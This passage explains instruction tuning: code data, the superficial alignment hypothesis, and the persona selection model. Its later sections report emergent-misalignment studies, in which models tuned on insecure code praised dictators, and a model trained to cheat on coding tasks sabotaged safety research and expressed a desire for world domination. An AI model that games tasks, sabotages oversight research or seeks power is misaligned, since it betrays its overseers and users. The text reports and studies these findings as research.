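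This suggests that accurate comments contribute little to the gains in reasoning. Descriptions may still help, because every altered solution came with its original instruction, and the model could learn from that pairing even when the comments were nonsense.

Fu and colleagues based their conjecture on the intuition that writing a procedure in code resembles solving a problem step by step. Waheed and colleagues rewrote the programs as numbered steps in plain English, which should have kept any benefit of working step by step, but this version generally did worst. Pseudocode, which keeps a program's loops and conditions but drops the exact syntax, often matched or beat real code on tasks other than writing code. Explicit structure thus seems to matter more than a list of steps. But the experiments all began with models that had finished pretraining, so they can't show where the models' reasoning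 first came from. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini grade the models' programs instead of running them, because the smaller models' code often wouldn't run.

### Commit messages and missing lines

A commit contains the old code, the new code and a message about the change. Tuning can use the old code and message as a request and the new code as the reply. *OctoPack*, a 2023 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, describes a collection of 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. Many commit messages contain little more than "update", so the researchers selected about 2 gigabytes whose messages read like instructions. They used these commits, along with OpenAssistant conversations, to tune StarCoder, an open base model for code. StarCoder's score on HumanEval rose from about 34% to 46%, but the whole gain can't be attributed to the commits because the tuning also used conversations.

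Such data trains a model to carry out requests, but programmers also want an editor to complete what they are typing. In infilling, the model receives the code before and after a gap and supplies the missing part. Many code models are trained to do this during pretraining, with special tokens marking the gap. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of code models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of problems solved by the base model, then by the tuned model.

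| Model | Filling in blocks, conditions and library calls | Filling in one line | Completing a function from its docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 38.5 → 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 47.0 → 49.4 |

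The tuned models did better when a docstring described what to write and worse when they had to work from the surrounding code. On the test in the first column, the relative loss grew with model size in both families.

A lower score needn't mean that a model has lost an ability. After tuning, the largest DeepSeek model solved only 11% of the problems in the first column, yet it filled in single lines almost as well as before. Chang and colleagues observed that tuned models tend to write unnecessary code around the part requested, which can break the program. They also acknowledged that their clean-up of the outputs may have missed some formatting errors. Some of the loss may therefore come from the tuned model writing too much code, though the programmer still gets a broken suggestion.

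To track the change during training, Chang and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on data from Magicoder, an open project. Magicoder's developers had made part of this data by having a language model write instructions to match snippets of real code. Across 12 checkpoints, the model became better at following instructions but generally worse at infilling. InstructGPT's benchmark losses were a similar side effect of tuning.

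### Whether code can teach its own meaning

A model might write good code by learning which symbols usually go together, without learning what programs do. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller discuss this possibility in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, such as the characters in a program, from meaning, which connects form to something outside it. A Java program's meaning is what it does when it runs.

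Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the valid Java code on GitHub, but without a compiler, the compiled instructions or any sample inputs and outputs. They argue that it would be unfair to ask this model for a program's output, because nothing in its training connects code with execution. They make the same argument about human language with a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on people's messages.

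Real code collections also contain unit tests. The test for `dotted` gives an input, "Tour", and the correct output, ".t.r". Both are text, so a model can learn from them through ordinary next-token prediction. Tests therefore provide the sample inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller excluded from their example.

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith investigated how much a learner could gain from such statements. In their 2021 paper, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, they imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context and always gets a true answer. The learner must label every expression so that two expressions share a label exactly when they have the same value in every context.

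In arithmetic, where 2 + 3 has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and labels the given expression with the first one that equals it. If 5 comes before 2 + 3 and 10 / 2 in the list, all three get the label 5. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

Variables make the task harder, since an expression like n + 1 can have a different value in each program. The following four lines adapt an example from the proof:

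```python
n = 5
def below():
    return n < M
print(below())
```

`M` is a constant built into the language, either a whole number or infinite, and the learner isn't given its value. Different programs can set `n` to different whole numbers. If `M` is infinite, `below()` always equals `True`, so the two should have the same label. If `M` is 1,000, `below()` is false once `n` reaches 1,000, so they need different labels.

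Suppose the learner asks about every `n` from 0 to 999 and finds that `below()` is true each time. `M` could still be 1,000 or infinite. A million more questions would leave the same doubt about a larger number, and asking whether `M` equals a particular number can only rule out finite values one by one. The learner has to stop at some point to assign a label, and wherever it stops, some value of `M` fits all the answers and makes the label wrong. So no procedure can work for every language of this kind.

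This result concerns perfect labels across a whole family of languages. A model could fail this standard and still correctly predict what most ordinary programs do. The proof also covers only what a learner can infer from statements of equality, so a learner might do better with other kinds of evidence.

A description saying that `M` is infinite could settle the example, but only for a learner that already knew what "infinite" meant. For a model trained on text alone, a docstring connects code to English words that the model may not understand either. Running `print(M)` would be more direct because the output shows the value, while an assertion only tests a guess.

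Execution has limits too. The docstring of `dotted` doesn't specify whether "y" is a vowel, and the test with "Tour" passes either way. Running the function on "Yes" returns ".s", so "y" counts as a vowel, but someone has to think to try that input. Two functions can return the same output for every tested input and still differ on another. Training that runs a model's own programs and rewards correct results gives the model many more chances to discover such differences.

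Unit tests and execution results can supply much of what was missing from Bender and Koller's Java example, because a program's output is often text or numbers. These can be included in training data, unlike the things most words refer to. A test could confirm that a function called `distance_to_paris` returns 344 for London, but it wouldn't connect "paris" in the function's name to the city.

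## The view that tuning teaches only format and style

A prompt such as Anthropic's 14 invented conversations can produce part of the effect of tuning. One possible explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) says that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning tuning, teaches "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

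A subdistribution here is one part of the range of text a base model can produce. The web contains quizzes, arguments, adverts and clear expert answers, and a base model gives some probability to each. According to the hypothesis, tuning moves probability towards the clear answers, which the model could already write.

The best argument for this view is that a small amount of tuning can be enough for a model to give good answers. A thousand examples cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots about. If a model tuned on them also answers well on other subjects, it must have learned about those subjects in pretraining.

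### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 requests with replies, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 from an academic collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant. For example, they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or mentioned other answers.

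The researchers tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on these examples with the ordinary supervised loss and no human feedback. As with InstructGPT, the model's predictions of unseen text got worse while its replies got better, so the researchers picked the final version by reading each version's replies to 50 development prompts.

Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's reply to LIMA's in 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, an earlier open dataset.

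In experiments with a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's replies. But filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one turn, yet the model could refer back to earlier messages in a conversation. In 6 of 10 test conversations, though, it stopped following the user's requests within three turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training examples and tuned the base model again from the start. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversations work, so the base model probably had most of this ability already. However, the test covered only ten conversations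 for each version.

Six more examples had a similar effect on layout. They showed replies with a required structure, such as a product page with three named parts. The tuned model could then write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although no example contained a marketing plan.

### What preference judgements cannot show

LIMA's raters had to imagine that they needed help from a "super-intelligent AI assistant" and choose the better of two answers. The form had no instruction to check facts. In one conversation in the paper, LIMA writes an essay about the Apollo 11 landing that wrongly has Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. A rater who liked the essay could easily miss the error.

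The comparisons also mix the effects of tuning with those of pretraining, because GPT-4, Claude and Bard all had different base models from LIMA. Measuring what extensive tuning adds requires a heavily tuned version of the same base model, but the only other model compared that was built on LLaMA was the Alpaca version.

The reasoning also has a gap. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough, but a few examples might also be enough to teach something other than format. Thirteen of LIMA's examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request, and the tuned model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Deciding whether to help someone is a choice about what to do, which is hard to describe as "format".

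In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how much people's approval of a model's replies can differ from the replies' accuracy. They tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT replies, mostly from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the tuned models' replies as good as ChatGPT's or better.

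However, on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT data didn't improve the results, but using a larger base model did. For the first two tests, the base models' prompts included worked examples, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain those results.

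One pair of replies shows why the raters' task was hard. When asked how one kind of reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and an imitator both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The two answers sounded equally authoritative, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitator's was wrong throughout.

These findings support LIMA's claim about where broad knowledge comes from, but they weaken its evidence for that claim by showing that raters can favor a model that lacks such knowledge. In one exception, Gudibande and colleagues tuned LLaMA on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, and LLaMA's accuracy on questions of that kind rose significantly and quickly approached ChatGPT's. The experiment can't show whether the tuning taught LLaMA new facts or made it better at producing facts it had already learned.

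### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the probabilities of individual tokens. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. Then, at each position in the reply, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

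Across 1,000 questions, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. For three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, the researchers classed 5% to 7% of positions as shifted.

The shifted tokens were mostly greetings, connecting words and warnings, such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". In a reply about the Chihuahua, the tokens giving the breed's name, weight and length were mostly unshifted. The base model could produce the answer if the researchers started it off with "Thank you for asking! The". The two models differed most at the start of a reply. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five.

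The method favours the hypothesis in one respect, because the base model always sees what the tuned model has written so far. The method therefore tests whether the base model would continue a good answer the same way, which is easier than starting one.

Counting tokens also gives every token equal weight. At these rates, a 250-token reply would have 12 to 18 shifted positions, and a single "cannot" at one of them can turn help into a refusal. Lin and colleagues still classify such words as stylistic.

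### How far a fixed prompt can replace tuning

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions and three sample questions with answers. The answers were friendly, usually gave a numbered list and ended with a summary. The researchers put the same prompt before every request, whatever its subject.

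GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With a bare template, the base model Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33. URIAL raised this to 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's tuned version. With the smaller Llama-2-7B, URIAL scored 4.33, below the tuned version's 4.47.

The scores for factual accuracy need some caution. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 3.14 with the template to 4.16 with URIAL, although its parameters were the same. The prompt may have drawn out more of what the model had learned, or GPT-4 may have given higher scores because the replies were polished, as Gudibande's raters did. Lin and colleagues also warn that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and acting as agents.

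*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores replies to a set of questions and follow-ups out of 10. Each cell gives the score for the first reply, then for the reply to the follow-up.

| Model family | Base model with URIAL | Official tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 |
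| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49, 5.86 | 7.31, 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned model on first replies only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. Its score on first replies was nearly the same for Llama-3-70B as for Llama-2-70B, while the tuned model's score rose by 1.6 points. Better tuning may account for some of that difference. Adding more good examples to the prompt helped a little, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

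URIAL performed worst on follow-up questions, partly because its sample conversations had only one turn. With two-turn samples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from its generation settings rather than its prompt. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored about 6.5 on first replies, compared with 7.0 with URIAL. The base model's performance dropped when the researchers sampled more randomly, whereas the tuned version did about equally well at every setting, because tuning had made good replies likely enough that random sampling usually produced them.

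### Following instructions without instruction examples

When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples and kept the answers, Mistral-7B v0.2's score on first replies fell only from 6.99 to 6.94. Showing the questions without the answers lowered it to 5.90. The model apparently needed examples of good answers, but not examples of how answers relate to questions.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found much the same when they changed the model's parameters. They tuned two base models on LIMA's replies without the requests. In other experiments, they tuned on both requests and replies, but only for a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. A language model compared each tuned model's replies with those of the same base model tuned on the full LIMA data, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would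 mean the two were equally good.

| Tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's replies without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Tuning on replies alone, without the requests, came close to ordinary instruction tuning. This does not seem to be because some replies restate the request. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's replies begin that way, and removing the restatements left OLMo-7B's win rate almost unchanged.

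A better explanation is that the base models could already match replies to requests. The researchers gave each model a request and compared the probability of its proper reply with that of a good reply to some other request. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave the proper reply the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. In the base model, both replies could still be much less likely than a continuation that didn't answer any request. Tuning on replies makes replies in general more likely, and the model's existing ranking then favours the proper one.

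The results with poems are harder to reconcile with LIMA's account. A model tuned only on poems still wrote biographies and recipes when asked, although its tuning included neither. So the base model must already have learned which format suits which request. Narrow tuning could teach quite trivial habits. The model tuned on maths problems often ended answers on other subjects with four hash signs and a whole number, as its training examples did to mark the final result.

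The model tuned on chess was the exception, answering almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, so the model easily learns to produce those opening tokens in response to anything.

They also questioned the inference from few changed tokens to a simple change. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could be very hard to work out which of the other 5% to change, and how. To find out whether the change from base model to assistant is simple, they wrote it out by hand. At each step they multiplied the base model's probabilities by those from a small set of rules:

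p(token) = p_base(token) · p_rules(token) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The first rule makes the end of the reply more likely as the reply gets longer. Another permanently raises or lowers the probability of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use when it wrongly refused to answer. The last penalises any token that has already appeared.

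With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about as many as it won after tuning on poems. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no facts and no description of any task, so whatever the model got right came from pretraining. But the model was still a mediocre assistant with these rules. Of the three sample replies in the paper, only an explanation of kickball properly answered the question. When asked how US states got their names, the model talked about the country's size and population.

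Such results would be weaker evidence if the base models' pretraining data had already included instructions. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo-7B because its developers had not deliberately included any, but the researchers had no such assurance for Llama-2.

### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

Researchers have supported the hypothesis with evidence from small datasets, prompts, and methods that tune only a small fraction of a model's parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all this evidence on one scale by measuring how many bits of information someone must add to a model for it to perform a task well.

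Their definition starts with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school maths, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches it:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

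A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to process English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. The researchers then define a second quantity, for programs that can use a model's weights θ (its parameters) free of charge:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two quantities is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. The restated hypothesis is that the second quantity is small for many complex tasks of practical interest, even at a high score. The researchers see no principled way to set limits for "small" and "high", so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

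In the experiments, a program is a Python script together with any data it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or extra parameters. Standard software libraries don't count towards the program's length. The researchers measure prompts and examples by their size after the model itself has compressed them, which takes −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so text that the model already expects adds almost nothing to the program's length.

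The experiments mostly used versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Much of that length is overhead. When a program used a prompt, as the shortest ones generally did, the script took 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only about 650.

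Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised the BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4. But the models needed slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

Longer programs generally trained the model on a selection of examples, and the longest stored extra parameters. A program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph, brought the large Olmo 3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and the researchers found no program of any length that scored much higher. To critics who found that scores keep rising with more tuning data, they reply that the hypothesis now specifies a target score, and some targets may need far more information than others.

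### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different points in training. The best program they found for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems when the model had random weights and 67.6% when it had pretrained weights. Pretraining therefore made good performance possible, but achieving it still took a program about 5 million bits long. For SmolLM3, scores on the same test levelled off only when the program reached 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

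After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved performance. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training drastically shortens the program needed to achieve it.

They point out that these lengths are only upper bounds. No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so a shorter one may always exist. The SmolLM3 figure shows how loose a bound can be. Fifty billion bits is about the size of the model's weights, which suggests that the program stored a complete new set of them. Those weights would have come from training on a dataset that the researchers put at about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. The program's length therefore doesn't measure how much information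 the task required.

Both models' post-training included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain why the tuned models needed such short programs, and they ran further tests on translation and on inference between sentences to check. If the pretrained versions in this comparison also came from the end of the first stage, mid-training may account for some of the apparent effect of post-training.

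More fundamentally, the measure doesn't count the information in a model's weights. Post-training on the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, and whatever the models learned from them is now in the weights, so it doesn't add to a program's length. A short program for a tuned model therefore shows that the ability is easy to use after tuning, but not how much the tuning added. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than any program had reached with the pretrained weights.

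### Whether a short program means a change of style

LIMA's version of the hypothesis covers both where a model's abilities come from and what tuning teaches. The 2026 version restates the first claim in terms of information and drops the second. Under its definitions, which don't mention format or style, any short addition would be superficial, whatever its effect.

The share of maths problems answered correctly rose from below 30% to 72%, which is a large change in what the model gets done. Some of the gain may come from format, since a bare base model can fail by rambling or by skipping the working. But we can't tell from the length of the program whether the prompt fixed the layout or showed the model a better way to solve the problems.

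Short additions can also change the substance of every reply. The instruction "Always give the wrong answer." has 29 characters, or 232 bits uncompressed. A model that followed it could keep the same tone and layout while getting everything wrong. Closely imitating one novelist's prose would change only the style, but it might take many pages of examples.

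## The view that tuning selects a character

A short instruction can change every reply if the base model has already learned to write in the voices of many speakers, because the instruction then only has to indicate which one is speaking. Tuning could work the same way.

To predict text well, a model has to take account of the people in it and the people who wrote it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants.

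Jacob Andreas made the general argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). Authors contradict one another, so a model that predicts all of them has no consistent set of beliefs. But each document comes from someone with particular beliefs and goals, and a model that infers them from the opening can predict the rest better. So a prompt works partly as evidence about who is writing.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer using the name janus, compares the base model to the laws of physics and the characters it produces to the things those laws govern. The laws of physics have no goals, but they govern people who do. By analogy, a character can have a goal that the model producing it lacks.

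Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied this idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023). Suppose a chatbot offers to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the player asks for the answer and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and his colleagues suggest that a model similarly keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one.

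In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that when Askell and colleagues wrote their 14 conversations, no assistant like the one they depicted existed yet, so a base model could not have read about one. The conversations showed how the character talked but gave little information about who it was. The model had to fill in the rest from other material, such as science fiction about AI and, for later models, text about ChatGPT.

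### Each training example as evidence

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned these ideas, which they credit to earlier writers, into an account of tuning called the persona selection model. It holds that pretraining teaches a language model a probability distribution over characters. When the language model continues a dialogue with a speaker labelled "Assistant", that speaker could be helpful, rude or manipulative.

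Tuning then supplies evidence. For each input x and reply y, training raises the probability of characters who would give that reply and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. For a character c, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | x, y) = P(c) · P(y | x, c) / Z

This formula has the same form as the one that reweights a starting model's replies by their reward, with characters in place of replies and Z in the same role. The result is still a distribution over characters, so later messages in a conversation can shift it again.

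Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99% chance of being a conscientious programmer and a 1% chance of being a saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, the programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time and the saboteur 20% of the time. When a user asks for insecure code, either one supplies it 90% of the time.

| Insecure replies in training | Probability of the saboteur if users asked for ordinary code | Probability of the saboteur if users asked for insecure code |
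|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 16.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 1.0% |

Each security hole that the user didn't request multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 20, but a requested one leaves the odds unchanged because both characters would have written it.

The outcome depends heavily on which characters are available. Suppose there is also a careless programmer, who leaves holes as often as the saboteur but starts out ten times as likely. The careless programmer stays ten times as likely however many examples follow, so the saboteur's probability can never exceed 1 in 11. Nobody has measured these starting probabilities in a real model, so it is much easier to explain a result this way than to predict it.

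### What a character has besides a style

According to both the superficial alignment hypothesis and the persona selection model, tuning mostly selects from what pretraining taught. In the superficial alignment hypothesis it selects a format, which determines how a reply looks, while in the persona selection model it selects a character, which also has beliefs, aims and habits that should affect its behaviour in situations the training never covered.

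Marks and colleagues describe several experiments of this kind. In one, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example claiming that the United States had 38 states. The training changed what the model asserted about states, even though the bird names contained no information about them. In another experiment, they trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, it behaved like the evil Terminator from the first film, which takes place that year.

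A model can learn a behavior from descriptions of it, without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of "an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Copying the format of demonstrations does not easily explain this result.

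The persona selection model allows for some abilities to come from tuning rather than pretraining. For example, no character in the pretraining data knew the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools. Marks and colleagues say that tuning teaches the model this syntax as something the Assistant knows.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of such replies depended heavily on the questions, with 20% on eight that the researchers selected and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.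 *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

In the control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code to use in a security course. The code was nearly the same, but the harmful answers to other questions largely disappeared. We would expect this result from the two columns of the invented example, and it is evidence against the idea that training on insecure code does damage regardless of context.

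Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports a similar result with cheating. When the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented these other behaviors.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code experiment with four models that had already been post-trained. GPT-4o rated how well the models' answers to eight open-ended questions agreed with human values, on a scale from 0 to 100.

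| Model | Before this tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

All four models scored lower after tuning on insecure code. The two Qwen models also scored lower after tuning on secure code, so some of their decline may come from the extra tuning itself.

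Costa and Vicente then had the models answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. After tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o's share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. If insecure code had only made the Assistant more sinister, the models should have played these other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful tuning damages the ability to portray characters as well as changing the default one. But much of the inconsistency also appeared after secure code, so the harmful content can't account for all of it.

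The control doesn't always give the expected result. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the same code framed as educational. The persona selection model predicts a lower rate for the educational framing. Both rates are low, and the effect may be too weak in a model of this size to show the difference.

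### Traits as directions in the network

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues started from a description of a trait, such as "evil", and produced replies with and without it. As Lambert explains, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups:

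v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Adding a multiple of a trait's vector v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers call this steering. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. When training data changed a trait, it also shifted the activations along the same vector as a prompt asking for that trait. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training, like a prompt, selects among characters.

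Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what harmful tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They called the pattern that most strongly controlled misaligned answers a "toxic persona". According to Marks and colleagues, this pattern was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Emergent misalignment also occurred in models without safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of that training. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment.

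*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced such patterns in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but tuning on synthetic instructions and replies with the same content did. The persona selection model offers a possible reason, which is that a harmful reply is evidence about the Assistant rather than about a villain in a story. But the synthetic replies also had a language model's phrasing, which may have contributed to the difference.

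Nadaf tested whether such patterns are just style. He gave the model identical replies after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since the replies were the same, any difference in activations had to come from the description. The differences had a common core across four subjects, and about 82% of that core lay outside the corresponding core for changes of style.

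Removing this core from the activations throughout harmful tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of directions of the same size changed nothing. Adding the core to the untuned Qwen model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Removing the core also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which makes the first result less clear. Nadaf took the core from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that the core came from pretraining.

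### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters by having three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaging the activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end.

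The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles. Steering models away from the Assistant along this axis made them more likely to lose their usual identity. When asked its name while playing a debugger, one model normally said it was Qwen. When steered, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

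Lu and colleagues also steered two base models along the same axis, towards the Assistant. Given the opening words "My job is to", the steered models wrote more often about being therapists or consultants and less often about a religious purpose. Tuning therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model could already portray, and to have added other traits, such as being an AI.

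The models can drift away from the Assistant identity, though. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when discussing code or writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Without a persona prompt, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of dangerous questions. With a prompt that assigned a harmful persona, they did so for between 65.3% and 88.5%.

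To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for how far the activations h must lie towards the Assistant end of the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

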